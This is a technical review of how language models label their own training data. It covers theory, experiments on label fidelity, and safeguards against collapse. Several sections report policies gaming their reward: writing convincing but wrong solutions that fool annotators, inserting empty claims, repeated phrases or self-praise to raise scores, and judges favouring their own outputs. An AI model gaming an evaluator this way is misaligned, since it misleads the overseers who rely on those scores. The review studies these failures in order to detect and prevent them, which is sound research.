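Companies with the strongest models have the best reason to use self-labelling, and several have described doing so. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, a model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chose between them according to one of 16 principles. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model, which it then used for reinforcement learning.

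People still had a large role. They wrote the principles and many of the harmful requests, and they supplied about 135,000 preference labels on helpfulness, while a model supplied about 183,000 on harmlessness. The model that wrote the first answers had also been trained on human preferences. Yuan and colleagues point out that, unlike in the self-rewarding loop, the reward model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so changes in the policy could not affect it.

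Anthropic still uses written principles. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. It did not say how much these rankings contribute to training compared with human labels or other sources.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar approach for DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. When no program could check an answer, the model evaluated it several times and the developers took the votes as feedback.

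Moonshot AI gave a fuller account of self-labelling in its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. The model compared its own answers in pairs, using several sets of written criteria. Some expressed the company's general values, some blocked known ways of gaming the scores, and staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first taught the model to judge by fine-tuning it on existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the model's judgement with results from tasks that a program could check, hoping this would also improve its judgement of tasks that a program could not check. Moonshot warns in the report that the criteria may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous.

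DeepSeek used self-assessment differently in DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs that it described in November 2025. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and DeepSeek trained a grading model to reproduce their scores. The model that wrote proofs then graded its own work, and part of its reward depended on the accuracy of that grade. It therefore received a higher reward for identifying a mistake in its proof than for grading the faulty proof as correct. In later rounds, repeated automatic grading replaced the mathematicians' scoring.

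In every case described in enough detail to tell, the model took over most of the labelling, while people still set the standard through written criteria, earlier preference labels or problems with known solutions. Other companies may do things differently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) caution in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that outsiders can observe the leading companies' practice only through what they publish.

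### How a model can improve without new information

Training a model on its own answers and scores can't give it knowledge it didn't already have. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory: processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. New prompts and scoring guides add a little information, but far too little to account for the gains from self-labelling.

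One explanation is that models are often better at judging answers than at writing them. Integrals, for example, can be hard to find but are easy to check by differentiation. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, used this difference to train Qwen 2.5 7B. The model wrote its own practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions without seeing reference answers. Its performance improved by 8%, enough to overtake GPT-4o on integration problems.

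*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference as the generation–verification gap. The model scores its own answers, the researchers give more weight to those with high scores, and the gap is the resulting rise in average quality. If the scores carry no useful information, the gap is zero and self-labelling provides no useful training signal. A version of the gap grows steadily with the computation used in pretraining. This fits the *CREAM* results, in which Llama 3 gained from self-labelling and the older Llama 2 did not.

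The gap probably disappears when judging and answering depend on the same knowledge. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will tend to write that date and approve it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-labelling as a way to bring out knowledge that a model has but rarely uses. They call the process sharpening. Training raises the probability of the answers that the model rates highly, until it gives them almost every time.

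In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 increases the largest at the expense of the others. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the formula squares every probability and rescales the results, and the correct answer rises to 56%. A second round that starts from the new policy takes it to 92%.

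The model now gives the correct answer nearly every time, up from 30% of attempts, without having learned any new facts. But the calculation doesn't depend on that answer being correct. If a wrong answer had started at 30% and the correct one at 10%, two rounds would have raised the wrong answer to 92% and cut the correct one to about 1%.

Sharpening therefore helps only if a model's most probable answers are also good. Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. On every task, at least one model did better this way than with its normal method of picking the most likely word at each step. They then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers, using combinations of model and task that had looked promising. Relative to its original accuracy, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini improved by 19% on competition mathematics and 12% on logic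 puzzles, but only 2% on school mathematics.

Selecting answers by their probability sometimes made results worse. One cause was that the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative. Another was length, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. The most probable answers were therefore often short and skipped the reasoning needed to get the right result. Written scores have the opposite bias and tend to favour long answers.

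The model also has to produce a good answer before training can make it more common. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely answer, ignoring logarithmic factors. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can avoid this limit, but the proof for those methods relies on further assumptions about the model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, most models answered most questions correctly at least once in 50 attempts.

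Sharpening doesn't fully explain the results from voting. Before training, Llama 3 8B scored 51.8% on GSM8K when it took the majority answer from eight solutions. After training on votes, a single solution was correct 63.9% of the time. If training had only taught the model to give its old majority answer every time, it should have scored about 51.8%. *TTRL* also reports models that score higher than their own earlier majority vote. This is probably because problems share methods, so a model that learns to set out its working carefully on problems where the majority is right can then solve others it used to get wrong.

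### A guarantee of consistency

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for repeated rounds of training. As in the simplest version of sharpening, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy assigns to it. In each round, the policy generates $n$ pairs of answers, and training fits the difference in reward within each pair. The next round starts from the resulting policy.

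The quality of the starting model enters through

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the starting model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer typically has a probability of one half, $\kappa_0$ is about 2. A model that spreads its probability over many answers has a much larger value. So does any model that writes long answers. If the likeliest word has a probability of 0.8 at every step, the likeliest answer of 20 words has a probability of about 0.012, and $\kappa_0$ is about 87. At 100 words, $\kappa_0$ is almost 5 billion.

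A single round fails on a prompt if the new policy still gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. For the hardest problems, Fu and colleagues show that the share of prompts on which this happens is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. A poorly initialized model fails because its likeliest answer hardly ever appears in the sample. The training pairs then contain almost no evidence that this answer ranks above the others. When $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, no algorithm that relies on such samples can bring the failure rate close to zero.

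For $T$ rounds, they prove an upper limit. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{where}\quad A = c^{-1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\left(1+\sqrt{cn}\right)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

- $n$ is the number of pairs per round.
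- $\delta$ sets how close to certainty the policy has to come.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives to its most likely answer, for any prompt and in any round.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the likeliest answer and the runner-up, again for any prompt and in any round.

The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, that the penalty for drifting from the previous policy is weak, and that the model can represent the best policy. The limit falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. The term $A$ doesn't depend on the number of rounds, while $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with each round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start, and that this is why self-rewarding works.

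The formula supports that conclusion only weakly. Since $c$ is the lowest value over all rounds, including the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. $B_T$ is therefore never larger than $A$, even after one round, so adding rounds can at most halve the limit. A poor starting model still makes the limit large through $c$. With the 100-word answers above, $1/c$ is at least 5 billion, and the limit is not useful until $n$ is of a similar size. The Skywork reward models used 26 million preference pairs, which is far too few. The guarantee is more informative for short answers, where a single text can have a substantial probability.

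The procedure covered by the proof also differs from most of those developers use. Yuan and colleagues, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and Moonshot all have the model read an answer and judge it against written criteria. The proof doesn't show that such judgements improve from round to round, or even stay stable.

Above all, the guarantee doesn't show that the model's idea of a better answer matches people's. The final policy counts as successful if it strongly favours its own most likely answer, so a policy that gives the same wrong answer every time meets the standard perfectly. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their analysis of the later rounds uses the same reward, so human preferences don't enter there either.

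When a model labels its own answers, the labels can be verified only by comparing them with something outside the training loop. Mathematics problems have correct answers to compare against, and code has tests. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades where they can't. They also observe that almost every new system in which a model criticises its own output relies on an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source.

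General requests have no such check. If a model gives a high score to a page of bullet points about dense bread when most readers would prefer two plain sentences, self-labelling will make bullet points more common. The model's scores will rise from round to round while its answers get worse, and the developers can find this out only from readers.

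## How self-labelling fails and how to guard against it

When a model labels its own answers, wrong labels can push the policy towards worse answers and can also damage the model's judgement, making the next round's labels less accurate. More accurate labels reduce the harm to the answers, and keeping the annotator's weights fixed prevents training from damaging its judgement.

### One bad round of labels

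Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated the two harms in an experiment on safety training. They measure an annotator by its self-reward fidelity:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\right]$$

Here $r$ is the policy's score for its own answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $o$ is the score from a trusted outside scorer. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the answers come from the current policy. If both scorers only accept or reject, $F$ is the share of answers on which they agree.

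The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote five answers to each prompt and marked each one safe or unsafe, with GPT-5 as the outside scorer. At the start, 89.9% of its answers were good by GPT-5's standard and fidelity was 84.8%. Three rounds of self-labelling raised the share of good answers to 92.2% and fidelity to 91.1%. The researchers then repeated the training but reversed some of the first round's correct labels. After that round, one copy of the policy kept labelling its own answers, while another learned from a frozen copy of the original model, which served as its annotator. The table shows changes in answer quality, in percentage points.

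| Fidelity in the first round | All three rounds, self-labelling | Last two rounds, self-labelling | Last two rounds, frozen annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Self-labelling gave almost no gain at a fidelity of 81% and a large loss at 72.1%. Only about half a point of that loss came directly from the wrong labels in the first round. The other 12.8 points were lost over the next two rounds, after the label tampering had stopped. With the frozen annotator, the loss over those two rounds was 0.1 points.

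In the control, the frozen annotator returned to its original accuracy after the first round. The experiment therefore shows that one bad round can ruin a model's later judgement, but not that a frozen annotator could be wrong 28% of the time in every round without doing harm.

The smaller Llama 3.2 3B started with a fidelity of 71.8%, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds without any tampering. The label mixing in *CREAM* reduced the drop, but answer quality still fell to 56.4%. The model improved only when the researchers corrected enough labels to raise fidelity to about 80%.

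A simple calculation shows how the damage spreads. If one small training step of size $\eta$ follows the gradient for better answers, the model's loss as an annotator changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{judge}} \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{judge}}, \nabla L_{\text{answer}} \rangle$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to answer better also improves the model's judgement, which fits the rise in fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%. If wrong labels turn the answer gradient far enough the other way, a training step makes the model's judgement worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this only for a single step, so their proof can't be used to predict when a whole run will collapse.

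Someone who controls only the training prompts can start the decline. When the researchers chose or altered prompts so that the 3B model misjudged more of its answers, its quality fell below 40%. Teams that gather prompts from outside sources should therefore measure fidelity on the prompts they will use.

Fidelity can also mislead when most answers are good. About 90% of the 8B model's first answers were good, so an annotator that accepted everything would have scored about 90%, higher than the model's actual 84.8%, while providing no information. It is safer to record both the share of bad answers that the annotator accepts and the share of good answers that it rejects.

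### Wrong answers that look right

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-labelling on school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each training problem, accepted or rejected them without seeing the solution, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. It had to answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed near 0.20. The difference between the two, called the judge-truth gap, reached 0.74.

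The acceptance rate $p$ has two parts:

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

- $a$ is the share of answers that are correct.
- $t$ is the share of correct answers that the annotator accepts.
- $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

Before training, the figures were

$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.716$$

The annotator accepted nearly all the correct answers but also two-thirds of the wrong ones. The gap was therefore already 0.51 before training, which added the remaining 0.23. Fidelity, as Zhu and colleagues measure it, was only about 48% at the start, far below the level at which self-labelling had helped their models.

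Training against correct answers instead of the model's verdicts raised accuracy by about 3 points and left the gap unchanged, so the inflation came from the self-labels and not from DPO. Longer answers weren't the cause either, because the wrong answers that the model judged correct were shorter on average after training. These answers were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic.

Subtracting $a$ from the formula gives the gap:

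$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the policy could write out its reasoning, it got 83.6% of a related set of problems right, so the gap could be at most 0.164. After training, it was 0.086. The annotator was still unreliable, accepting 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. A small gap at high accuracy may therefore hide an annotator that would fail on harder problems.

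Other annotators, without any training of their own, accepted many of the same mistakes. The next table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each one accepted.

| Annotator | Before the policy's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's starting model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
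| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

If the three models on the panel made mistakes independently, all three would accept a wrong answer about 47% of the time after training. They actually did so 55% of the time, because they tended to miss the same errors. All three judged how convincing a finished solution looked, and the policy had learned to write convincing ones. Using the panel's verdicts as the training signal raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by a Qwen3 14B model not used in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

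The failure may not appear in every run. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and annotator, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed about level in the other two, so one clean run is weak evidence that a method is safe.

### What longer training does

In a short training run, a model's judgments of its own answers can work almost as well as an answer key. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained the base version of Qwen3 4B on school mathematics by asking the model whether its own answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. Results were similar whether the annotator changed with the policy or stayed frozen, probably because the model judged these easy problems well enough.

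When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, either making empty claims that the answer was the only logical one or endlessly repeating the final number. Averaging the verdicts of the policy and three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers included the correct answer in the annotator's instructions for 10% of prompts, and was only slightly lower when they did so for 1%.

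Surprisingly, 1% was enough, and the logarithm in the reward may help explain why. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary problem. The reward rises by about 0.1. If the annotator can detect that the answer is wrong, the probability might be 0.001, which gives a reward of −6.9. With 1% of prompts treated, this lowers the average reward by about 0.07, which nearly cancels the gain. With 10%, the reduction is seven times the gain.

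Training with a frozen annotator can also fail this way. In the same experiments, accuracy also peaked and then declined with frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 annotators. Freezing prevents the annotator from getting worse, but with enough training the policy can still find the weaknesses the annotator started with. Researchers call it over-optimization when the policy keeps raising a score that has stopped tracking quality.

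Rewards based on votes or on the model's confidence follow the same pattern. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3 1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell with nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, rewarding low uncertainty per word filled them with repetition, and rewarding agreement with the majority vote led to a slower decline.

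Runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable over 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also reports that collapse grows with the number of problems and with the model's uncertainty before training. Adapting a model to a few dozen problems is therefore less risky than training a general model this way.

Some tasks avoid the collapse because checking an answer is far easier than finding it. He et al. had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then verify their own expressions. The verdicts' accuracy dipped at around step 200 and then recovered, and the models kept improving.

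Tasks without a correct answer lack this protection. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy on counselling conversations and another on short stories. The annotators were reward models trained on human preferences, so this was not self-labelling, but the same pattern appeared. The reward models' scores kept rising over 200 steps, while quality on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

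The answers also became longer and more alike. About 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the known exploits helped only briefly, because the policy learned new ones. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test pairs, 78.5% and 78.6%, so the problem could not be detected from test accuracy.

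Growing overconfidence makes these problems harder to spot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence, and this is easy to try in self-labelling. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two small models revised their multiple-choice answers over several rounds, and their confidence drifted further from their accuracy. Those models are old, and most of the tests used prompting without training. Recalibration helped, but it only rescales confidence, so it can show which labels to doubt but can't correct them.

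### Before training starts

The first job is to measure fidelity on answers from the current policy, with verdicts from people or a stronger model. Zhu and colleagues could tell a healthy run from a damaged one with 32 outside labels, and with 256 their estimates were on average within 0.1 points of the full result. A team that measures only once should allow for more error. The standard error of a measured share is

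$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}$$

If the true fidelity is 80%, 256 labels give a margin of about 5 points either way. With 32 labels the margin is 14 points, too wide to distinguish 80% from 72%. At a dollar per human label, the 256-label check costs $256.

If 90% of the answers are good, a sample of 256 will include only about 26 bad ones, too few to estimate what fraction of bad answers the annotator accepts. The team should keep sampling answers to difficult prompts until it has at least a hundred bad ones.

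The result is valid only for the instructions used to measure it. When Zhou had Llama 3.1 8B choose among the same programs under strict and then lenient instructions, the gap went from −0.11 to +0.72. The team should settle the wording before measuring, and measure again if the wording changes.

A fidelity below about 80% is a reason to use an outside annotator. That figure comes from two Llama models on one safety task, so it is only a rough guide. A trial of two or three rounds gives better evidence, since much of the damage in the safety experiment appeared after the first round.

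The trial and the full run both need hidden checks, which are problems with known answers that never appear in the training prompts or the annotator's instructions. A few hundred are enough. For code, the checks can be automated tests, and even a crude test is useful. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a model whose programs could no longer run, although the annotator's score hardly changed. A simple syntax check would have revealed the fault.

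### Making the annotator answer first

An annotator that sees a finished solution tends to follow it. Zhou told Qwen3 4B to solve each problem independently before judging, and it still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the model to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept only if the two answers matched. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, although the policy's solution was visible throughout.

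If the annotator's answer is truly independent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This sets a limit:

$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the share of the problems that the annotator solves correctly. Qwen3 4B solved 93%, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. The 71.9% under the ordinary instruction shows that it wasn't really solving the problems on its own.

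In two rounds of training that used this kind of verdict as labels, the annotator did not see the policy's solution and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

Its success also depended on an unusually large difference in accuracy between the annotator and the policy. The same model got about 20% right as the policy, which had to answer without reasoning, and 93% as the annotator. A policy that already reasons at full length lacks this advantage, and its second attempt will often repeat the mistake in its first. The limit $1-s$ is then too high to be useful. On programming problems, committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter annotator, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter annotator that could rarely solve the problems.

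### Freezing or refreshing the annotator

A frozen copy of the starting model is a sensible default labeller. In the safety experiment with unaltered prompts, answer quality was 91.5% with the frozen copy and 92.2% with ordinary self-labelling. With prompts chosen to cause misjudgements, the figures were 87.7% and 74.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a compromise that lets the annotator change slowly. At the start of each round, they identify which weight changes would alter the model's verdicts on 16 fixed answers, and they halve that part of every update. This took 2.4% more time. Quality reached 91.9% with ordinary prompts and 85.2% with the harmful ones. The compromise also kept the fragile 3B model at 84.4% instead of 45.4%. On a Qwen model with harmful prompts, it did slightly better than freezing (81.7% against 79.4%), so neither method is always better.

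Freezing the annotator for too long can also limit improvement. *J-Zero* (2026) reports this effect with a frozen annotator, whereas one trained alongside the policy sustained improvement. The co-trained annotator was a separate reward model, so updates to the policy didn't directly change its weights, as they would if the policy judged itself.

A team can get some of both benefits by refreshing the annotator only if the new version passes a test. Both versions judge the same recent answers, for which the team has outside labels. The new version takes over only if it accepts no more bad answers and rejects no more good ones than the old version.

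### Adding outside labels

One percent of 60,000 prompts is 600 problems with known answers, which public datasets often supply for free. Starting with 10% is safer if enough are available, since accuracy was slightly more stable at that level. These problems need to be separate from the hidden checks, or the policy will train on the problems meant to reveal its faults.

Where people must supply labels, the routing method described earlier can send them the pairs that the model is most likely to get wrong. Training can also penalise specific faults as they appear. Every five steps, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 of the policy's answers and describe any suspicious habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A second model then checked all new answers and deducted points for these habits. With these penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the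 story score was 60.5 instead of 54.8. The model that described the habits also scored the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the result, but a different evaluator found a similar advantage. The method can only react to habits that have already appeared, and it needs an extra model call for every answer.

### When to stop

Over-optimization can begin at very different points in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a hidden bonus to an annotator's scores for a feature such as self-praise, and also recorded the scores without the bonus so they could identify exactly when over-optimization began. The policy started exploiting the bonus anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and in two of eight settings it never did. Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to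 contain the feature. Once it began, the share of answers with the feature usually grew by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Checking every 50 steps should therefore catch most cases before every answer contains the feature.

The team should write down its stopping rules before training. Four signs are worth including:

- The annotator's scores rise while accuracy on the hidden checks stays level or falls.
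- The annotator accepts a growing share of wrong answers.
- Answers keep getting longer or shorter without becoming more accurate.
- The same opening, phrase or theme spreads across unrelated prompts.

The judge-truth gap will vary a little by chance. With figures like those at the start of the mathematics experiment, the gap measured on 256 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 4.5. A rise of 14 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. Training in that experiment raised the gap by 23 points.

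General benchmarks scored by a language model can miss the problem. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the policy learned to praise its own answers. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The hidden checks should therefore come from the task the policy is training on.

After stopping a run, the team should go back to the last version that passed the checks and restore the annotator from the same point. Further training is unlikely to repair the model. When Zhu and colleagues extended two damaged runs to six rounds, quality kept falling, to 41.4% in one and 25.6% in the other.

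### Tasks where no answer can be checked

Chen and colleagues rank the signals used for self-improvement, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. Several of the safeguards above depend on the higher-ranked signals and fail for advice, fiction or ordinary conversation.

Committing to an answer first is the clearest example of a safeguard that doesn't carry over to open-ended questions. If someone asks why their bread is dense, a good reply may recommend something different from the annotator's own advice, so a mismatch doesn't show that the reply is bad. Zhou suggests having the annotator commit to written criteria instead, but leaves this for future work. Open-ended questions also have no known answers to mix in. Human preference labels are the natural replacement, but the success with 1% of prompts came from mathematics, where replies can be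 checked against a correct answer, so human labels for 1% of prompts may not be enough.

Hidden checks and fidelity still work in a weaker form, with people's choices in place of correct answers. People often disagree about which summary is better, so a fidelity of 75% on summaries might be as good as anyone could expect, and the 80% threshold from the safety experiment doesn't apply. It is better to compare how often the annotator agrees with people with how often people agree with each other on the same answers, and to repeat the comparison with fresh answers as the policy changes.

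Neither freezing the annotator nor watching for changes in length or repeated phrases requires an answer key. Parts of an open-ended task may also be checkable, such as a word limit or whether a quotation appears in its source. For everything else, people have to read a sample of the policy's latest answers during training. A reader would notice the word "galactic" in story after story long before the reward model's score showed a problem.

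## Testing the trained model without repeating the annotator's bias

A team that labels its preference pairs with GPT-4o may also use GPT-4o to score the finished policy. A high score could then mean that the policy has improved, or only that it has learned to match GPT-4o's biases. A different evaluator may share those biases if it belongs to the same model family or was trained on GPT-4o's outputs.

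### How the annotator's taste leaks into the score

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect when the evaluator and the model that supplied the training data were the same model, when one was derived from the other through training, and when both belonged to the same family, such as GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and the three large models then compared the copies' answers. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred the copy it had taught to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's copy in only 36.8%, so each evaluator declared its own student the winner. If $a$ and $b$ are these two win rates and $m$ is their average, the leakage score on a benchmark without ties simplifies to

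$$\frac{a-b}{4\,m\,(1-m)}$$

which here gives 18.4%. When the two copies are about equally good, $m$ is close to one half and the score is simply the gap between the two win rates.

Averaged over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage is common but not universal. The score doesn't show which of the two evaluators is biased. When three people compared answers to 100 of the questions, Gemini was found to be the most biased and Llama the least.

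Li and colleagues then varied the relationship and the training method, using GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B.

| What the policy learned from | Evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| A model's answers | the same model | 23.6% |
| Answers by that model's student | the original model | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model's answers | a close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| A model's answers | an older relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
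| A model's preference labels, through DPO | the same model | 5.2% |
| A few of a model's answers, shown in the prompt | the same model | −2.7% |

The DPO result is the most relevant to preference training. Training on the annotator's labels passed on much less of its bias than training on its answers did, but the figure comes from one pair of annotators and one offline run. A long online run, with many more labels, could well pass on more. Datasets such as UltraFeedback also include answers written by the annotator, and training on those can pass on more bias than training on the labels alone.

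Evaluators can favour their students without recognising them. The three large models did no better than guessing when asked whether a related student had written an answer. However, a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had picked up distinct styles. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for a GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, warning the evaluator to be impartial didn't help.

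### How much of an evaluator's self-preference is deserved

Leakage is closely related to self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to favour its own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank an answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. This controls for the answer's quality, because both ranks are for the same answer.

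On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so hiding names offers little protection. Models also favoured answers from their own family by 1.27 places, although that average includes the answers they wrote themselves.

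A model can also prefer its own answers because they are better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the whole panel also put it first, and its bias was only 0.97 places. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on problems with known answers. When exactly one of two mathematics solutions was correct and Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was right 97% of the time. But when the wrong solution was its own, it still chose it 86% of the time.

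That 86% may reflect the evaluator's ignorance more than its bias. A model that got a problem wrong probably can't tell a good solution from a bad one, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the evaluator's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The remaining preference was larger for some strong models, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, for which it was 19 points on general knowledge questions.

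Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that models show much less self-preference when checking answers against clear criteria than when choosing the better of two answers, but the bias remains. They had models judge whether programs passed specific tests, then ran the tests to check the verdicts. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. On medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

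A good evaluator therefore needs to be unrelated to the annotator and able to do the task. An unrelated model that can't solve the problems will make the first kind of error that Roytburg and colleagues found, and a policy can learn to exploit that error.

### Who evaluated the well-known results

The table covers results described in earlier sections.

| Work | Annotator | Main evaluator | Did the gain hold with people or on other tests? |
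|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 | people | Yes, on summaries and short dialogue |
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2 | people | Yes, on the same kinds of task |
| Yuan and colleagues | the policy | GPT-4 | Partly: the researchers preferred later versions on 50 prompts, but factual accuracy fell |
| *CREAM* | the policy | correct answers | Yes for Llama 3, barely for Llama 2 |
| Prasad and colleagues | the policy's votes | correct answers | Yes, especially on school mathematics |
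| *Olmo 3*, first update of its pipeline | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) and eight other benchmarks | Barely: up 24 points on AlpacaEval, 1 point on the others |

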